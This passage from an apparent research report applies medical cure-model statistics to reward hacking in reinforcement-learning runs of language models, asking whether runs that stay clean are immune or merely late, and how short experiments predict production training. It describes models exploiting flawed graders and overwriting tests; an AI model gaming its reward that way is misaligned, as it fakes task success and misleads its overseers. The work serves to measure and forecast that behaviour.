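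The other concerns what the laboratory can observe. Suppose it had so many runs that it knew S(t) exactly up to step 200, where S(200) = 0.60. It could then choose any c from 0 to 0.60 and set

S_u(t) = (S(t) − c)/(1 − c)

for the susceptible runs up to step 200, letting this curve fall to zero afterwards. With c = 0.60, every susceptible run has hacked by step 200. With c = 0.30, 43% of the susceptible runs are still clean. With c = 0, all the clean runs are late. Each choice reproduces the observed curve perfectly, so no number of 200-step runs could rule any of them out. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) makes the same point about patients. Unless one assumes a form for the susceptible group's curve, an event after the end of the study looks the same as no event ever.

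Sufficient follow-up removes this ambiguity, meaning that the study lasts at least as long as the latest possible onset in a susceptible run. Ross Maller and Xian Zhou proved in 1992 that the final level of the Kaplan–Meier curve converges to c, as the number of subjects grows, if and only if this condition holds. If follow-up is too short, the final level overestimates c because it includes late runs. Taken literally, the condition fails at any finite horizon for every susceptible curve mentioned so far, because exponential, Weibull, lognormal and gamma-mixture onset times have no maximum.

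A laboratory can still estimate c, the immune fraction, by assuming that susceptible runs have a constant hazard. The best fit to the 20 runs is then c = 0.58 with a mean onset of 69 steps. The usual 95% interval, based on the drop in log-likelihood, runs from 0 to 0.78. With ten times as many runs and the same pattern of onsets, the interval would shrink to about 0.50 to 0.65. Even then, the best heavy-tailed model with no immune runs would fit almost as well, with a log-likelihood only 0.2 lower.

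The precision comes from the assumed formula. Under a constant hazard, the share of susceptible runs that are still clean shrinks by the same factor in every equal stretch of training. In the 20 runs, S drops by 0.35 in the first 100 steps and by 0.05 in the next 100, or one seventh as much. If each later drop is also one seventh of the one before, the later drops total 0.008 and S levels off at 0.592. More runs would measure the two observed drops more accurately but would provide no evidence that the factor of one seventh still applies after step 200.

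### Looking at the gap after the last onset

Statisticians have developed tests of whether follow-up is sufficient. The oldest, from Maller and Zhou, uses the gap between the last event and the end of the study. If the laboratory stopped too early, onsets would still be arriving near the end, so a long gap would be unlikely. As Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, explain, the test estimates the probability of a gap at least as long as the observed one:

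α_n = (1 − N/n)^n,

where n is the number of subjects and N is the number of events in a window as long as the gap, ending at the last event. A value below 0.05 counts as evidence of sufficient follow-up.

The last onset in the 20 runs is at step 166, which leaves a gap of 34 steps before the runs end. The window from step 132 to step 166 contains only that onset, so α_n = 0.95^20, or about 0.36. This is too high for the laboratory to conclude that follow-up is sufficient.

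Now suppose the run that hacked at step 166 had hacked at step 101 instead. The gap would be 99 steps, and the window would stretch from step 2 to step 101 and cover all eight onsets. Then α_n would be 0.6^20, which is below 0.0001. Moving one onset among 20 runs would change the result from no evidence to apparent near-certainty. Yet with the parameter values in the table, the cure model would make the data only 1.9 times as probable as the heavy-tailed model would, compared with 1.1 times before.

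The test goes wrong here because it uses the rate of onsets in the window to predict the rate in the gap. That is reasonable if the window is short and the rate is steady. If the window covers most of the run, a high count may only show that onsets were more frequent early on, which happens with or without immune runs. If 20 runs followed the heavy-tailed model in the table, α_n would fall below 0.05 in roughly four out of ten such experiments, even though no run was immune. Maller and Zhou themselves noticed that the test could give false positives at more than its nominal rate.

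They later proposed a stricter version, now called the q_n test, which uses the count in the window directly. In *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data*, Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar (2021) showed that in large samples with insufficient follow-up, the probability of at least k events in the window, not counting the last event, is (3/4)^k. The count must exceed 9.41 to be significant at about the 5% level. The data set has only eight onsets, so it could not pass no matter when they occurred. The count is zero if the last onset is at step 166 and seven if it is at step 101. A count of seven gives a probability of 13%, compared with less than 0.01% under α_n.

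The q_n test can be hard to pass even with decades of follow-up. Maller and colleagues applied it to 4,248 patients with one type of brain tumour, whose survival curve appeared to level off at 0.32. The last death came 435 months after diagnosis and the longest follow-up was 503 months, but only three other patients died in the 68 months before the last death. The test gave a probability of 0.42, so they did not accept the apparent plateau as a cure fraction. In a much larger group with other tumour types, the death count for the equivalent period was 13 and follow-up passed the test, even though the final flat stretch was short.

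The q_n test does not assume a particular formula for the whole survival curve, but it does assume that, if follow-up is insufficient, the onset rate is smooth and positive near the end. In a large sample, the test's window is then so short that the rate hardly changes within it, but twenty runs are too few for that. Yuen and Musta also cite simulations in which q_n gave too many false positives, and more of them as follow-up got longer.

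### Extending the tail beyond the horizon

Statisticians can use extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, to estimate c when follow-up is too short. They assume that the far end of the susceptible group's curve follows one of a few general patterns, and they use that pattern to estimate how many events are still to come.

Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018), in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes*, mainly consider heavy tails, in which the share of susceptible subjects still at risk eventually falls as a power of time, so each doubling of the time multiplies that share by the same factor. In the 20 runs, S falls by 0.10 between steps 50 and 100 and by 0.05 between steps 100 and 200. If each further doubling brings half the previous drop, the remaining drops of 0.025, 0.0125 and so on add up to 0.05. The estimate of c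 is therefore 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

The estimate of c depends on the choice of a fraction y, because the method compares the curve at the horizon, at y times the horizon and at y² times the horizon. The calculation above used y = 0.5. With y = 0.4 the estimate is 0.40, and with y = 0.6 the two drops between these points are equal, so the formula divides by zero. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom choose y by resampling the data, and their simulations use samples of 1,000 subjects.

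Even with unlimited runs, the horizon has to be late enough for the curve to follow a power law. Applying the formula with y = 0.5 to the exact curve of the heavy-tailed model in the table gives an estimated share of susceptible runs of about 6, when the true share is 1. The curve eventually approaches a power law, but at step 200 its successive drops are still almost equal, so the formula adds up a long series of drops that hardly shrink.

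Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, instead assume a lighter tail, which covers exponential, Weibull, gamma and lognormal curves. They estimate c by comparing the drops over two equal stretches before the horizon and continuing the trend, as in the calculation with the factor of one seventh. If the estimate is well below the final level of the Kaplan–Meier curve, they conclude that follow-up was insufficient.

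This estimator gives c = 0.59 for the exact heavy-tailed curve in the table if the two stretches cover the whole 200 steps, and 0.54 if they cover the last 100. No run is immune under that curve, so the true value is zero, but more runs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.59 or 0.54. *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* (2025) considers both light and heavy tails, but telling which applies still requires data from far enough into the tail.

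The test from Xie and colleagues assumes that follow-up is sufficient unless the data show otherwise, whereas α_n and q_n assume that it is insufficient. In one of their simulation settings, 30% of subjects were immune and follow-up was too short. The test detected the short follow-up in 13% of samples of 400 subjects, the smallest size they simulated, and in 94% of samples of 1,800, the largest. With 20 runs, a failure to detect insufficient follow-up would be very weak evidence that follow-up was sufficient. Yuen and Musta recommend assuming that follow-up is insufficient when in doubt, because wrongly accepting a plateau leads to a wrong immune fraction.

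### Allowing for a few late onsets

A strict latest onset is unrealistic, so Yuen and Musta propose a weaker condition. They call follow-up "practically" sufficient if the probability that a susceptible subject has the event after the study ends is below a small tolerance ε, such as 1%. Under the first model in the table, 3.6% of susceptible runs are still clean at step 200, so even if that model were correct, 200 steps would be too few to meet a 1% tolerance. Getting below 1% would take 276 steps.

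Their test assumes that the rate of events does not rise again late in the study. The user also has to choose a time τ after which an event is practically impossible. If follow-up is insufficient, at least a share ε of the susceptible runs must reach onset between step 200 and step τ. Since the rate cannot rise, the rate at step 200 must then be at least about

ε(1 − c)/(τ − 200).

A lower rate is evidence that follow-up is practically sufficient. Because c is unknown, the test replaces 1 − c with the share of runs that have already hacked.

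For the 20 runs, with ε = 0.01 and τ = 400, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.4/200 = 0.00002 onsets per run per step. At that rate, all 20 runs together would produce one onset every 2,500 steps on average, so a final 100 steps without an onset would not rule out that rate. Rejecting it at the 5% level would take about 1,500 runs, all going 100 steps without an onset.

Choosing τ is even harder than finding enough runs. A cancer specialist may have decades of records showing how late a relapse can come, but how late reward hacking can begin is still in dispute. A laboratory that sets τ at 400 assumes that no susceptible run would start hacking at step 2,000. The assumption about the rate may also fail if the model learns a skill late in training that makes a new exploit possible.

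### RECeUS and the follow-up still needed

A procedure called RECeUS, which Selukar and Othus introduced in 2023, combines the choice of model with a check on follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe the steps. The user fits exponential, Weibull, gamma and log-logistic curves, each with and without an immune group, and picks the model with the lowest AIC. If that model has an immune group, two further conditions apply. The estimated c must be above 2.5%, and the ratio

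r = S_u(T)/S(T)

must be below 5%, where T is the longest follow-up time. The ratio compares the share of susceptible subjects still at risk with the share of all subjects still at risk.

For the 20 runs, the exponential cure model has the lowest AIC in this group, at 111.1, compared with 111.8 for the best model without immune runs. The estimated c of 0.58 passes easily, but r is 0.055/0.60, or about 9%, so RECeUS rejects the cure model. If the last onset moves from step 166 to step 101, r drops to about 4% and the cure model passes. RECeUS is less sensitive than α_n, but a single run can still change its result. It also compares only the curves on its list, which does not include the heavy-tailed gamma mixture. That mixture's best fit would have an AIC within 0.05 of the cure model's.

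Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence from one arm of a clinical trial, which had 261 leukaemia patients and up to 7.3 years of follow-up. The last event came at 4.6 years. The best model with a cured group had an AIC about 21 points better than the best model without one. The estimated cure fraction was 0.32, r was 0.6%, and the q_n count was 19. Doctors also had independent reasons to believe that some patients with this disease are cured, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put such clinical judgement before any statistics. Laboratories have no comparable record of training runs that never reward hacked.

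In August 2026, Silva-Resende and colleagues published a method that also estimates how much more follow-up is needed. It first compares the final level of the Kaplan–Meier curve with c from a fitted cure model. If the final level is significantly higher, the curve has not yet reached its plateau. The method then uses the model to calculate when the curve will come within a chosen distance of c, or when the share of susceptible subjects still at risk will fall below a chosen tolerance.

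They use Weibull curves, which include the constant hazard as a special case. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the 20 runs ends at 0.60, and the best constant-hazard fit gives a c of 0.58. Under that fit, the survival curve would come within one percentage point of c at about step 258, and 99% of susceptible runs would have hacked by about step 318, after another 118 steps of training. Under the heavy-tailed model in the table, reaching 99% would take about 700 billion steps. The calculation is therefore useful for planning only when there are good independent reasons to trust the assumed tail.

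### Few runs, all stopped at the same step

Medical studies often have hundreds or thousands of subjects, whereas reward hacking experiments usually have five to twenty runs per recipe, and often fewer. If 12 of 20 runs are clean at step 200, the 95% interval for the share still clean at that step is 36% to 81%. The clean runs may all be late, so without assumptions about the tail, c, the share of runs that would never hack, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81.

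Pooling runs from several recipes would provide more runs but can hide insufficient follow-up. Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, warn that follow-up can be long enough for a whole population but too short for a subgroup. Suppose that 90% of the susceptible runs come from a recipe with a mean onset of 20 steps and 10% from a recipe with a mean onset of 80. At step 200, fewer than 1% of all susceptible runs are still clean, so the pooled data meet the practical standard, even though 8% of the susceptible runs from the slower recipe are still clean.

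Patients also join and leave a study at different times, so a few usually have much longer follow-up than the rest. In one group of 106 transplant patients that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined, the median follow-up was 0.84 years but the longest was 17.7 years. The few patients with long follow-up gave some evidence about late events, whereas training runs that all stop at step 200 give no evidence about later steps.

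Stopping every run at the same step also makes a plateau look more convincing than it is. Statisticians often take a long flat stretch containing many censored patients as a sign of sufficient follow-up. In the 20 runs, all 12 clean runs are censored at the end of the curve, as they would be whether they were immune or late.

A common stopping step also changes the tests. Maller and colleagues' factor of 3/4 depends on their assumption that censoring times vary continuously. If all runs stop together and onsets arrive at a steady rate near the end, the factor is 1/2. The probability of seven other onsets in the window would then be 1/128, or 0.8%, instead of 13%. But the steady rate would have to hold across the whole window, which reaches back to step 2 in the altered data set. Some methods suit a common stopping step better. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed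 distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) assumes that some subjects are censored exactly at the end of the study, but its method still needs a large sample and a correct assumption about the tail.

This kind of mistake also happens in medicine. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a comparison of six cancer trials at an earlier and a later follow-up time. Cure models fitted to the earlier data sometimes gave quite different estimates of mean survival from those fitted to the later data, and the direction of the error was unpredictable. In another example, researchers had up to 1.6 years of follow-up on 48 transplant patients. The full data gave little support for a model with a cured group, but when the researchers cut the follow-up at one year, the evidence supported one. They suspected that the change came from less reliable reporting after the first year, when active monitoring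 ended.

### When no run hacks

Some recipes have produced no hacking at all, and their results are the easiest to misread as immunity. If n runs all reach step 200 clean, the likelihood under a mixture cure model is

[c + (1 − c)S_u(200)]^n.

This equals one, its highest possible value, if c = 1. It also equals one for any other c, including zero, if the susceptible runs never hack before step 200. The result therefore fits every immune fraction from 0 to 1. The tests don't help, because there is no last onset from which to measure a gap. Maller and colleagues call this case ambiguous and exclude it from their calculations.

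Clean runs limit how common hacking can be before the horizon. After 20 clean runs, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of runs would hack within 200 steps. After ten clean runs, the limit is 26%. This second limit applies to the low-learning-rate recipe of Deng and colleagues if all its runs were clean. But both limits are on the share of runs that are susceptible and have already hacked, (1 − c)(1 − S_u(200)). If that share is 5%, then 95% of runs may be immune with all the others hacking by step 200, or half may be immune with a tenth of the others hacking by then, or none may be immune with 5% of all runs hacking by then.

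Short runs also put only a weak limit on the hazard, which is the chance per step that a run starts hacking if it hasn't already. If the hazard is constant and the same for every run, 20 runs of 200 steps with no hacking imply, with 95% confidence, that it is below 0.00075 per step. Every run could still hack eventually, with an average onset as early as step 1,335.

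## Predicting long production training from short experiments

A laboratory usually runs short experiments to predict what will happen in a longer run, such as the production run that trains a model for release. Suppose it has the 20 runs of 200 steps from the previous section and plans a production run of 2,000 or 20,000 steps. The cure, heavy-tailed and constant-hazard models fit those 20 runs about equally well but give very different predictions for the longer run.

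### From 200 steps to 20,000

If only the length of training changes, the chance that a run clean at step 200 hacks by step t is

1 − S(t)/S(200).

Under the heavy-tailed model, for example, the chance of hacking by step 2,000 is 1 − 0.404/0.614, or 34%.

| | Clean at step 2,000 | Clean at step 20,000 | Run clean at step 200 hacks by step 2,000 | By step 20,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure model | 60% | 60% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
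| Heavy-tailed model | 40% | 26% | 34% | 57% | 100% |
| Constant hazard | 0.4% | effectively none | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |

If the laboratory continued its 12 clean runs to step 2,000, it should expect an average of 0.3 of them to hack under the cure model, about four under the heavy-tailed model and nearly all 12 under a constant hazard. Under the heavy-tailed model, about 65% of the remaining clean runs would stay clean through each further tenfold extension, so the share of clean runs would keep falling toward zero.

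The predictions are closer together just after the horizon. The chance that a clean run hacks by step 250 is about 1% under the cure model, 4% under the heavy-tailed model and 13% under a constant hazard. Short runs can therefore give a laboratory a useful range if it wants to train for 50 more steps, but not if it wants to train ten times longer.

Predictions vary widely even under a single statistical model. Assuming a constant hazard for susceptible runs, the 95% interval given earlier for c, the immune fraction, was 0 to 0.78. Across that interval, the predicted share of runs that have not reward hacked by step 2,000 ranges from 0.4% to 78%.

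The laboratory could average the three predictions, weighting each model by the standard exp(−AIC/2). This gives a 38% chance that the production run is still clean at step 2,000. Without the constant-hazard model, the average rises to 51%. The result depends heavily on which models the laboratory includes, so the single figure looks more precise than it is.

### After ten clean runs

Suppose instead that the laboratory runs a recipe ten times for 200 steps and sees no hacking. If every run has the same constant hazard h, the chance of this result is exp(−2,000h), because the ten runs contain 2,000 steps in total. Setting it to 5% gives

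h = 3.0/2,000 = 0.0015 per step,

which is the 95% upper limit. A production run of 2,000 steps with that hazard would stay clean with probability exp(−3), or 5%. The ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a 95% chance that the production run hacks. This holds for any number of clean runs whose combined length equals the length of the production run.

To bring the limit on the chance of hacking within 2,000 steps down to 5%, the laboratory would need about 117,000 clean steps. It could get them from 584 runs of 200 steps or 59 runs of 2,000 steps. Both options take about the same amount of training, but the longer runs would support the claim without any assumption about how the hazard changes after step 200.

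That assumption matters because the hazard may rise during training. In the programming runs of Beigi and colleagues, the model's recognition of the flawed grader passed a set threshold at about step 47, and its reasoning about the exploit passed one at about step 103, but sustained hacking began only at about step 164. If ten such runs had stopped at step 150, the same calculation would have put the hazard below 0.002 per step and the chance of onset in the next 50 steps below 10%, even though sustained hacking would have begun about 14 steps later.

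### How cure models have fared in medicine

Health agencies often have to decide whether to fund a treatment while many patients in its trial are still alive. Medical statisticians therefore extrapolate survival curves well beyond their data, and later records show how accurate the extrapolations were.

In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues analysed six leukaemia trials twice, first with the data available when each trial's results were unblinded and then with longer follow-up. Cure models gave a higher mean survival with the early data than with the later data in four trials, a lower one in one trial, and a similar one in the other. A laboratory that made the more common error, overestimation, would expect too many of its runs never to reward hack.

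A good fit to early data doesn't prevent this error. *Projecting Survival With Cure Mixture Models* examines a data set in which survival eventually levelled off at around 20%. The researchers cut the data at yearly intervals and fitted several models to each cut. The cure model fitted best, yet it greatly overestimated the cured share until the data clearly showed deaths slowing down.

For drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, extrapolations have often erred in the other direction. In *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit*, Monnickendam compared extrapolations from early trial results with longer follow-up. The extrapolations underestimated mean survival over the later follow-up period in 184 of 271 cases. Every type of model that didn't include a group of cured patients often underestimated it. The accuracy of models that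 did include one varied greatly with the formula for uncured patients, and Monnickendam recommends against fitting these models to immature data.

Researchers know the true cured share in a simulation but not in a real trial. In *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction*, Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues (2021) simulated patients of whom 25% were cured, and drew survival times for the rest from a Weibull curve. They fitted models after two, four and eight years of follow-up, when about 53%, 15% and 0.3% of the uncured patients were still alive. After two years, the model with the correct formula and a more flexible version of it estimated the cured share at 30% to 35% on average. Two models whose parameters could change over time estimated it at about 45%.

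None of the cure models extrapolated well from two years of data, not even the one with the correct formula. Longer follow-up helped more than additional patients. With 100 patients and the shortest follow-up, the correct model had a mean squared error of 1.73 in the log hazard. Increasing the number of patients to 600 reduced the error to 0.84, but keeping 100 patients and moving to the middle length of follow-up reduced it to 0.34. This suggests that a laboratory with a fixed budget may find fewer, longer training runs more useful than many short ones.

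The simulations also show that a model with an accurate cured share does not necessarily forecast accurately. After two years, the models that estimated a cured share of 45% predicted the hazard better overall than the flexible model that estimated 30% to 35%. A cure model with a lognormal curve for uncured patients fit the early data about as well as the others, but its extrapolations were still biased after eight years.

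Models without a cured group did much worse in these simulations. That is weak evidence for using cure models to predict reward hacking, because Kearns and colleagues built a cured group into every data set and supplied the cure models with the correct death rates for cured patients. There are no comparable figures for the long-term hazard of reward hacking in a training run that has stayed clean.

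Kearns and colleagues also discuss an earlier case study with simulated trial data. When fitted to 40 months of data, its cure models underestimated the cured share for overall survival but overestimated it for survival without disease progression. In the second case, the true cured share was 15%, while the models estimated 43% at 40 months, 15% at 153 months, and 0% with complete follow-up, when the 95% interval ran from 0% to 100%. All the simulated patients eventually died, including those cured of cancer, so a plateau that was real over 153 months disappeared over a full lifetime. A plateau in reward hacking could disappear in the same way if the clean runs had a very low hazard rather than immunity.

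Cure models have sometimes predicted well. In the ZUMA-1 trial of a lymphoma treatment, cure models fitted to one year of data accurately predicted survival at four years, while standard models did not. *Estimating the loss of lifetime function using flexible parametric relative survival models* tested extrapolations on Danish cancer records and found that no model was consistently best, though cure models had a slight advantage where patients' mortality returned to normal. *Capabilities of Mixture Cure Models Using Progressively More Censored CAR-T Therapy Survival* (2024), on a treatment that re-engineers patients' immune cells, concludes that cure models are unlikely to predict long-term survival accurately when more than 60% of the data are censored. Of the 20 training runs, 12 are censored, which is exactly 60%.

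### How production training differs from a longer experiment

All the predictions above assume that the production run uses the same recipe as the experiment, but a production recipe may differ in ways that change the hazard from the first training step onward.

Production training may use more rollouts per step than an experiment, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how many chances the model has to find an exploit. Suppose an experiment uses 256 rollouts per step for 200 steps, while the production run uses 2,560 for 2,000 steps. The production run has ten times as many steps but 100 times as many rollouts. The experiment's survival curve should be extrapolated to step 2,000 if the onset of reward hacking depends mainly on the number of updates, or to step 20,000 if it depends mainly on the number of rollouts. Under the heavy-tailed model, the predicted share of runs that have not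 hacked is 40% in the first case and 26% in the second.

Larger batches also average out more of the random variation between rollouts, so runs of the same recipe may become more alike. If chance early in training decides which small-batch runs become immune, the immune fraction might be 60% in the experiment but close to zero or 100% in production, and no one could tell which from the small-batch runs alone.

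The learning-rate schedule can also make a short run a poor guide to the start of a long one. If a cosine schedule falls to zero over 2,000 steps instead of 200, the learning rate at step 200 is still 98% of its peak. The learning rate summed over those 200 steps is about twice the short run's total, ignoring the brief warm-up. A plateau caused by the falling learning rate in the short run could therefore be absent from the first 200 steps of production.

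A production run may also change its training problems as the model improves. Researchers often put easy problems before hard ones, but in experiments by Deng and colleagues, this order led to hacking earlier than many alternative orders did. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are grouped late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with an exploit. A short experiment that covered only the easy problems would miss the period of highest risk.

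During training, a model may also learn to carry out exploits that were previously too difficult. None of the three statistical models in the table allows for a hazard that rises after step 200. Suppose the cure model is correct for the first 1,000 steps, but a newly learned skill then gives every clean run, including those previously immune, a hazard of 0.005 per step. Only about 0.4% of runs would still be clean at step 2,000, compared with the 60% that the cure model predicted. The hazard could instead fall if the model being trained gets better at solving problems honestly.

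Engineers can lower the risk by monitoring a production run and fixing flaws as they find them. But Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes in its training environments had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. A production run can therefore contain many exploitable flaws at once, whereas most experiments study one.

### Many flaws at once

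Suppose that a production run contains 50 flaws and that each, on its own, would leave 90% of runs immune. If immunity to one flaw is independent of immunity to the others, the share of runs that would never exploit any of them is

0.9^50 = 0.005,

or about 0.5%. Even if each flaw left 99% of runs immune, only about 61% of runs would escape all 50. For 95% of runs to escape, each flaw would have to leave about 99.9% immune.

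The 0.5% figure depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. If the same runs were immune to every flaw, perhaps because they learned to solve the problems honestly before finding any exploit, 90% would escape. The groups of runs immune to each flaw could also overlap less than independence implies, and then fewer than 0.5% would escape. Learning one exploit might make a model more likely to learn another, but that would not reduce the share that escapes them all, because the effect begins only after the first hack.

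Testing each flaw separately gives a fairly weak limit on the combined risk. Suppose the laboratory tests each of the 50 flaws in ten runs, and all 500 runs are clean at step 200. Taking one run per flaw gives ten sets of 50, and each set simulates one production run with all the flaws present. Ten clean sets show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of such production runs would hack by step 200. This assumes that the flaws act independently and that the production run tests each one as thoroughly as its own experiment did. If the combined hazard is constant, the chance of a hack by step 2,000 could still be as high as 95%.

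Each flaw may receive less training in production than in the experiment. If a production run splits its rollouts equally among 50 flawed environments and uses the same number of rollouts per step as the experiment, 2,000 production steps would give each flaw only as many rollouts as 40 experimental steps. Adding flawed environments therefore increases the number of possible exploits but can slow the discovery of each one. A forecast for production must account for both the number of flaws and the number of rollouts per flaw.

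### What SimHack can forecast

Deng and colleagues developed SimHack to predict the onset of hacking under a new recipe from runs that used other recipes. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack or something else. It estimates the starting probabilities by sampling 1,024 answers per problem from the untrained model in the test-overwriting environment.

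At each simulated step, SimHack selects the problems that the recipe schedules and randomly draws the outcomes of their rollouts. It calculates each rollout's advantage much as GRPO does, then updates the probabilities for every problem. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, relative to any other outcome. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

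Δ_new = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η follows the recipe's learning rate. The number b is the direct push from the rollouts in the current batch, and A makes the existing change grow or shrink. Both depend on which outcomes appeared and on fitted values for how strongly one problem affects another. A successful hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on problems that are not in the current batch.

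For their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight recipes for a four-billion-parameter model 100 times each, and compared these simulations with ten real runs per recipe. The recipes differed in settings such as problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts. SimHack's median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the recipes.

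Predictions from five real runs of each target recipe had an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The median of five runs can easily be unrepresentative, whereas SimHack can average over many simulated runs. SimHack's advantage was much smaller for the 20th percentile of onset, which indicates when the earliest hacking is likely. Its loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs, on a score that penalises forecasts more for being too late than for being too early.

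The errors varied between recipes. Doubling the rollouts per problem to 32 gave an error of 19%, while quadrupling them to 64 gave 8%. Putting the problems most prone to hacking last gave 18%. The lower learning rate gave an error of zero, probably because of how censored runs were scored, as described earlier. In further comparisons that changed one factor at a time, the predictions usually got the direction of the change in onset right, but not always its size.

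SimHack can also save compute. Its ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three of the larger runs at about 49 GPU-hours each. A laboratory could then simulate many problem orders with little extra compute and choose those likely to delay hacking. Deng and colleagues tested eight orders and found a correlation of 0.79 between the simulated and real onset of hacking.

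These results don't show that SimHack can predict a much longer run. Deng and colleagues fitted and tested it on runs of similar length, all at most a few hundred steps long. A 20,000-step simulation would be reliable only if the fitted influences between problems remained accurate as the model changed. Ding's warning about changing influences in neural networks applies here too. The reference and target recipes must also draw on the same pool of problems, so SimHack can't forecast the effect of environments added later.

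Very rare exploits are also hard to forecast. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems gives about a million answers, which would probably not include an exploit with a probability of one in ten million. SimHack replaces zero estimates with a small positive probability, so its forecast for such an exploit would partly depend on that arbitrary value.

### What a laboratory can claim from short runs

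Of the laboratory's 20 runs, 40% reached onset within 200 steps, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. This figure estimates how often further runs of the same recipe would reach onset within 200 steps. It would apply to the first 200 steps of a production run only if the two recipes matched over those steps, including the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

For later steps, the laboratory should report a range of predictions and the assumptions behind them. The three models predict that between 0.4% and 60% of runs will still be clean at step 2,000, and uncertainty in their parameters widens that range. Kearns and colleagues recommend comparing extrapolations from several models, including models without a cured group when it is uncertain whether one exists, and warn against overinterpreting the estimated cured share.

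If none of ten 200-step runs shows reward hacking, the 26% upper limit on the chance of hacking applies only to further runs of that length. For a production run of 2,000 steps, the laboratory's prediction should still allow for a chance of hacking as high as 95% if the hazard per step is constant, and higher if the hazard may rise.

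## Experiments that could tell immune runs from late ones

### Continuing clean runs or starting new ones

The laboratory with 12 clean runs out of 20 could narrow its range of predictions with more training. If it had enough compute for another 21,600 steps, it could either continue all 12 clean runs from step 200 to step 2,000 or start 108 new runs of 200 steps each.

Continuing the clean runs is a much better test. As calculated earlier, it should produce about 0.3 hacks on average under the cure model and about four under the heavy-tailed model.

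| Clean runs that hack by step 2,000 | Chance under the cure model | Chance under the heavy-tailed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.7% |
| One | 22% | 4% |
| Two | 3% | 12% |
| Three or more | 0.2% | 84% |

If no run hacks, the result is about 115 times as probable under the cure model as under the heavy-tailed model. A single hack would favour the cure model by about five to one, and two hacks would favour the heavy-tailed model by about four to one. Late hacks would also favour the heavy-tailed model, which predicts 2.7 onsets after step 400 among the 12 runs, compared with 0.01 under the cure model.

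The 108 new runs would do little to distinguish the models, because both predict that about 42 will hack. Only the timing of when runs start hacking within the first 200 steps could help, but typical results would be just four or five times as probable under the true model as under the other. The new runs would mainly give a more precise estimate of how many runs hack by step 200.

Even if no runs hacked, refitting both models to the longer data would reduce the cure model's advantage from about 115 to about 33. The refitted heavy-tailed model would still predict that a fifth of the remaining clean runs hack between steps 2,000 and 20,000. Extending fewer runs further would not solve this. If the laboratory used the same compute to continue three runs to step 7,400, the chance of seeing no hacks under the heavy-tailed model would be 14%.

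The test works only if the learning rate has not decayed by step 200, because no run can learn to hack at a rate of zero, and raising the rate again would change the recipe. A laboratory that may want to extend its runs should plan the schedule for the full 2,000 steps or keep the rate constant. It also needs to save the state of the optimiser, the part of the algorithm that turns rewards into parameter changes, because common optimisers keep running averages of past updates. It should continue every clean run, since continuing only the most suspicious ones would bias the result.

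Longer training also repeats the same problems more often. In Deng and colleagues' main environment, a run of 200 steps goes through the problems about three times, and a run of 2,000 steps would go through them about 32 times. If the model memorises honest solutions through this repetition, it has less to gain from hacking. This effect of longer training might not occur in a production run with more problems.

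If the laboratory didn't save its checkpoints, it could start new runs and stop each one as soon as it hacks. Under the cure model, 21,600 steps would be enough for about 17 such runs, and about ten of them would not have hacked by step 200. This is nearly as good as continuing the original 12.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. At the average GPU time per step in Deng and colleagues' test-overwriting runs, 21,600 steps would take about 5,500 GPU-hours with the four-billion-parameter model and 1,200 with the smaller one. Hidden-word runs are far cheaper. Prime Intellect reports that a 100-step run took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so 21,600 steps would cost about $140 at the same rate. However, a hidden word adds reward even to a perfect response, so these runs can't show whether honest success makes a model immune.

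This experiment is a proposal. The longest published extensions only doubled the length of training.

### Branching from a clean run

A run that stays clean after a long extension may have been immune from the start or may have become immune during training. To find out which, the laboratory could copy the run at different points and continue the copies with new sampling seeds. No published study appears to have done this with clean runs.

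One set of branches would start from the run's first step. They must keep anything that the original seed fixed before the first rollout, such as the order of the problems or the random starting values of added parameters. Otherwise they are new runs of the recipe and provide no evidence about this one. If the original run was merely lucky, each branch has about a 39% chance of hacking within 200 steps, so the chance that none of ten branches hacks in that time is less than 1%.

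The other set would start from the run's last checkpoint, at step 200, and train for another 200 steps. The "usual rate" in the table is 39%, the share of ordinary runs that hack in their first 200 steps.

| Branches from the first step | Branches from step 200 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hack at the usual rate | Hack at the usual rate | The run was lucky |
| Stay clean | Stay clean | The run was immune from the start |
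| Hack at the usual rate | Stay clean | The run became immune, or its hazard became very low |
| Hack at the usual rate | Hack more often than usual | The run was approaching onset when it stopped |
| Stay clean | Hack | Something fixed at the start delayed onset without preventing it |

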